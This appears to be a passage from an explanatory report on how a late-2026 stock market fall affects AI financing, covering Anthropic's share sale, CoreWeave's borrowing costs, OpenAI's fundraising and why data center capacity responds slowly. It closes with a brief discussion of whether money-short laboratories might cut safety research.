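Investors could first respond to the post on Monday 23 November, when the Nasdaq rose by 6.5%. Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia that morning moved the market so strongly that nobody can tell whether the post raised or lowered share prices. The rise is therefore not good evidence that investors ignored the warning or welcomed it.

The direction of the market would have been hard to interpret even on a quiet day. Investors who took Wang seriously might buy AI shares because the companies would become more powerful, or as insurance against losing their jobs, but they might also sell because they expected new laws or a catastrophe. Either a rise or a fall could therefore mean that investors believed the warning, and no change could mean that buyers and sellers had canceled each other out.

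Friday's fall is no better as evidence about the proof. Alpöge announced the proof on the day the Nasdaq lost 5.3%. The ten-year Treasury yield also fell that day, as yields had often done around AI releases. But investors were already selling Nvidia over its accounts, and frightened investors often buy government bonds, which lowers yields. Andrews and Farboodi needed 30 releases to find a pattern in bond yields, and they found none in Nvidia's shares.

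## Whether falling share prices slow AI development

AI laboratories need huge amounts of computing to build better models, and investors provide much of the money for it. A fall in share prices could therefore slow AI development even if the investors who sold were wrong about the technology. But a fall affects data center construction only indirectly, because a company neither gains nor loses cash when investors trade its existing shares with each other.

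### From a share price to a data center

Falling share prices most directly affect sales of new shares. A company that needs $3 billion must sell about 56 million shares at $53.13 each, but about 76 million at $39.46. Each new share entitles its buyer to part of the company's future profits, so at a low enough price the existing owners may prefer to build less.

Falling share prices also make borrowing more expensive. Shareholders lose their money before lenders do, and a company with valuable shares can sell some to repay its loans. When the shares fall, lenders have less protection and charge more interest. NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) pointed out that rising interest rates also increase borrowing costs for AI companies, which still need to borrow billions for data centers.

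Technology companies also pay staff partly in shares. An engineer promised 10,000 shares at $100 expects $1 million. If the price halves, the company can grant another 10,000 shares, pay the $500,000 difference in cash that it could have spent on computing, or risk losing the engineer to a competitor.

Finally, data center developers that borrow against long leases must convince lenders that they will finish the building and that the customer will be able to pay. Anthropic has a $45 billion contract with Nscale, a British data center company, but may be able to cancel it if Nscale can't finance its West Virginia site or delivers late, according to inews24's *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어* (2026), a Korean report citing the Financial Times. If lenders hold back, Anthropic could therefore lose computing capacity even while it has plenty of cash.

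### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November, the day before the Nasdaq lost its gain for the year. The sale raised $81.3 billion, and a private placement, a sale of shares to selected investors, raised another $26 billion, according to *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026). Microsoft and AMD took part in the placement.

A little of the $81.3 billion may have gone to existing shareholders. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) cited a filing showing that co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold more than $280 million of stock in the offering.

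The shares then moved a great deal:

| Date | Share price | What 980 million shares would raise at that price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, offer price | $83.00 | $81.3 billion |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $109.3 billion |
| 20 November, close | $88.30 | $86.5 billion |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | $80.3 billion |
| Low of that week | $73.85 | $72.4 billion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $104.3 billion |
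| 4 December | about $120 | about $118 billion |

Later changes in the share price did not affect how much Anthropic had raised. Someone who bought at $83 and sold at $81.91 lost $1.09 a share, but Anthropic kept the $83. It also received no more money when the shares recovered.

Investors had first expected Anthropic to list at a valuation of $2 trillion, but it listed at $1.5 trillion. At the higher valuation, the same number of shares would have raised about $108 billion, or $27 billion more. The weak market probably explains some of that shortfall, though the early estimate may simply have been too high.

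Anthropic's shares missed the rally of 23 November, when Jensen Huang returned to Nvidia, and rose later for other reasons. Part of the rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the shares because the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close on 30 November. Dina cites an estimate that such funds could buy up to 30% of the shares offered. The shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). But they kept rising afterwards, gaining 8.3% to a record close on 3 December, as 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026) reported.

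Anthropic's current share price already affects the value of staff pay, and it will affect how much the company raises if it sells more shares. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Has Jumped 20% Since Its First Close in November*, noted that a lock-up on the shares had not yet expired. A lock-up bars early investors and employees from selling for a set period after a listing, and its end often puts downward pressure on the price.

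Anthropic probably won't need to sell more shares soon. At the third quarter's rate of operating loss, $81.3 billion would last more than 35 years. But if Anthropic's $895 billion of spending commitments fell due evenly over ten years, that money would cover only the equivalent of 11 months of them, and customer revenue would have to cover the rest.

### CoreWeave's borrowing costs

CoreWeave buys chips, largely with borrowed money, and rents them out. It first sold shares to the public in March 2025, at $40 each. The price was $53.13 on 13 November, according to *CoreWeave-Aktie nach -24%* (2026), and had fallen to $39.46 a week later. Like Anthropic, CoreWeave kept the money it had already raised, but it needs new money much more urgently than Anthropic does.

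CoreWeave had about $50 billion of debt in October, according to EconoTimes' *Data Center Stocks Fall as Investors Reassess AI Expansion Timeline* (2026). Burns (2026) reported in *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks* that one of its bonds fell to 79.25 cents on the dollar on 20 October, a month before the Nasdaq's low. The bond pays 9.75% a year on its face value, so an investor who bought $1,000 of face value for $792.50 would receive $97.50 a year and $1,000 in 2031, a return of about 16% a year.

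CoreWeave still pays only 9.75% on that bond, but investors who can earn 16% by buying it won't accept much less on a similar new one. Borrowing $10 billion would cost about $1.6 billion a year in interest, compared with $975 million at the old rate.

CoreWeave's secured loans, which give lenders a claim on particular assets if it fails to pay, fell much less. They were trading at 97 to 100 cents on the dollar, which suggests lenders trusted the assets more than the company. So CoreWeave may still be able to borrow at tolerable rates for a project with good collateral.

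CoreWeave can also sell shares. Luke Yang, an analyst at Morningstar, said the company had relied on debt because it was cheaper than selling shares, and that shares or convertible bonds were now the "natural choice". CoreWeave still found a buyer after its shares had fallen below their 2025 offer price. On 7 December it announced that the trading firm Jane Street would invest another $3 billion in its shares, according to 中财网's *AI资本支出预期大幅下调 新云股集体承压* (2026).

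Smaller companies had already struggled in October. The Australian company Firmus dropped its planned stock market listing within three days of starting to promote it. South Korea's Elice set its offer price on 6 October, the day of the Nasdaq's record, and its shares lost 32% on their first day of trading.

### Who can pay without investors

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are much safer, because a low share price doesn't reduce what advertisers and cloud customers pay them. If borrowing became too expensive, they could build less and pay for it from profits. In late October, when prices were already falling, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon each signaled that they would keep spending on data centers and chips (Kitson, 2026, *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*).

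OpenAI depends on investors but isn't about to run out of money. Forlini reported that it expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026, and that a person familiar with its finances told Fortune it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is available to spend, it would last almost three years at the 2026 rate. The company has also promised to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of 2029, according to 中财网's *OpenAI收入增长停滞 Anthropic展现盈利潜力* (2026). It can't keep that promise without much more revenue or outside money.

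### Spending plans after 20 November

OpenAI is the clearest case of a large AI company struggling to raise money after share prices fell. In September it was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it later lowered its target to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. By the start of December it had secured about $11 billion and given investors more time, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026).

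The lower valuation only slightly increases how much of the company OpenAI must sell to raise money. Raising $20 billion means selling about 1.6% of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, compared with 1.4% at $1.4 trillion. OpenAI's difficulty is finding enough investors who want the shares even at the reduced price. One adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy client was interested.

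November's fall in share prices explains only part of OpenAI's financial trouble, since demand was already weak and the company's revenue had stalled. Competition for investors' money may have mattered as much. An investor in both companies said, "The biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI" (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*).

As of 8 December, there were no reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft or Meta had cut its own spending plans. An unannounced delay to a single project could easily go unnoticed, and the companies' next quarterly results aren't due until late January.

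But analysts have lowered their forecasts. In early December Bloomberg Intelligence cut its estimate of 2027 to 2030 spending by "neoclouds", companies such as CoreWeave that specialize in renting out AI computing, from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion. It also cut its forecast for Microsoft's data center spending by 11% and Amazon's by 2%, according to Yam News' *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成* (2026). The reasons included high Treasury yields, weak credit markets and trouble with permits and construction.

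Bloomberg Intelligence expects neoclouds and hyperscalers together to spend about 40% more in 2027 than in 2026. It expects their spending to keep growing in 2028, but by less than 10%.

### Why computing capacity responds late

Data centers that open in early 2027 were mostly planned and financed long before the Nasdaq fell. Suppose a company has 300 units of computing capacity, opens another 100 each year, and takes two years to build each data center. At the end of 2026 it stops approving new ones:

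| End of year | Capacity if it keeps approving projects | Capacity if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 300 | 300 |
| 2027 | 400 | 400 |
| 2028 | 500 | 500 |
| 2029 | 600 | 500 |
| 2030 | 700 | 500 |

The decision would have no visible effect on capacity before 2029. Total capacity would shrink only if the company also stopped replacing its old chips.

Companies can react faster by buying fewer chips for buildings that are nearly finished, but take-or-pay contracts limit how much they save. They also have little reason to change plans for 2029 because of a few bad weeks. A longer slump would be more serious. Hank Smith, head of investment strategy at Haverford Trust, told NPR that AI shares could stay "out of favor" through 2027.

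Delays alone won't show that falling share prices are slowing AI development. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be delayed*, had already warned of delays in July. By mid-October, companies had delayed, withdrawn or failed to get approval for at least 47 large US projects that year. Cheaper financing wouldn't speed up a project that is waiting for a grid connection, and more expensive financing may not delay it further.

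### The telecom collapse and the difference with chips

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable, expecting internet traffic to grow even faster than it did. Croucher cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond study of the sharp rise in their capital spending and the many bankruptcies that followed. WorldCom and Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in 2002. Demand eventually caught up, and the networks stayed useful after many of the companies that built them had failed.

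Bankruptcy can make a technology cheaper. If a network cost $10 billion to build and its owner wants a 10% return, it has to earn $1 billion a year after running costs. Someone who buys it out of bankruptcy for $1 billion needs only $100 million a year for the same return, and can charge customers much less.

AI data centers would only partly repeat this. Buildings and grid connections last for decades, so a new owner could wait for demand, but the income from chips falls too quickly for that. In the earlier example of a chip whose income falls by 30% a year, leaving it unused for the first two of its five years would forfeit about 61% of its lifetime income. The same two years are only 8% of the life of a cable that lasts 25 years.

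Cloud companies also have to keep spending to maintain their computing capacity. After 2002, phone companies could stop laying cable and still have nearly all of their network years later, whereas a cloud company's capacity would shrink and become outdated if it stopped buying chips. But much of the new cable lay unused at first, while AI computing still seemed scarce in the autumn of 2026. If it stays scarce, others would quickly put a bankrupt company's chips to use.

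### What a slowdown would do to AI progress

Fiona Cincotta, an analyst at the brokerage StoneX, thinks slower data center construction could affect "the speed at which Anthropic can develop". This is plausible because laboratories need computing to train models and to run the experiments that improve them. But nobody knows how much a given loss of computing would slow progress, since researchers also find ways to do more with the same chips. Richard Saperstein of Treasury Partners, an investment firm, sees a benefit in slower spending, which he thinks would "extend the cycle over a longer time period".

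Others expect the richest companies to strengthen their position relative to the rest. Some industry executives think the number of neoclouds could fall from hundreds to between seven and ten, according to inews24. Croucher, who thinks AI itself can thrive without many of its financiers, expects the companies with the strongest businesses to win. The Bloomberg Intelligence forecasts fit this view, because the cuts were much deeper for neoclouds than for Microsoft or Amazon. The forecasts are harder to reconcile with AI development continuing at full speed, since the hyperscalers are unlikely to replace all of the missing $515 billion.

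Falling prices might also lead laboratories to cut safety work first. Research on making AI controllable rarely brings in revenue soon, so a laboratory short of money might move staff and computing from that research to products. But safety testing can also protect sales, because businesses may avoid a model that behaves unpredictably, and cutting a small team would save little compared with the cost of computing. Checking whether laboratories made such cuts would require figures from each one on the staff and computing it assigned to safety before and after the fall. Even those figures wouldn't show whether a laboratory had kept its safety staff but given them less time to test each model.
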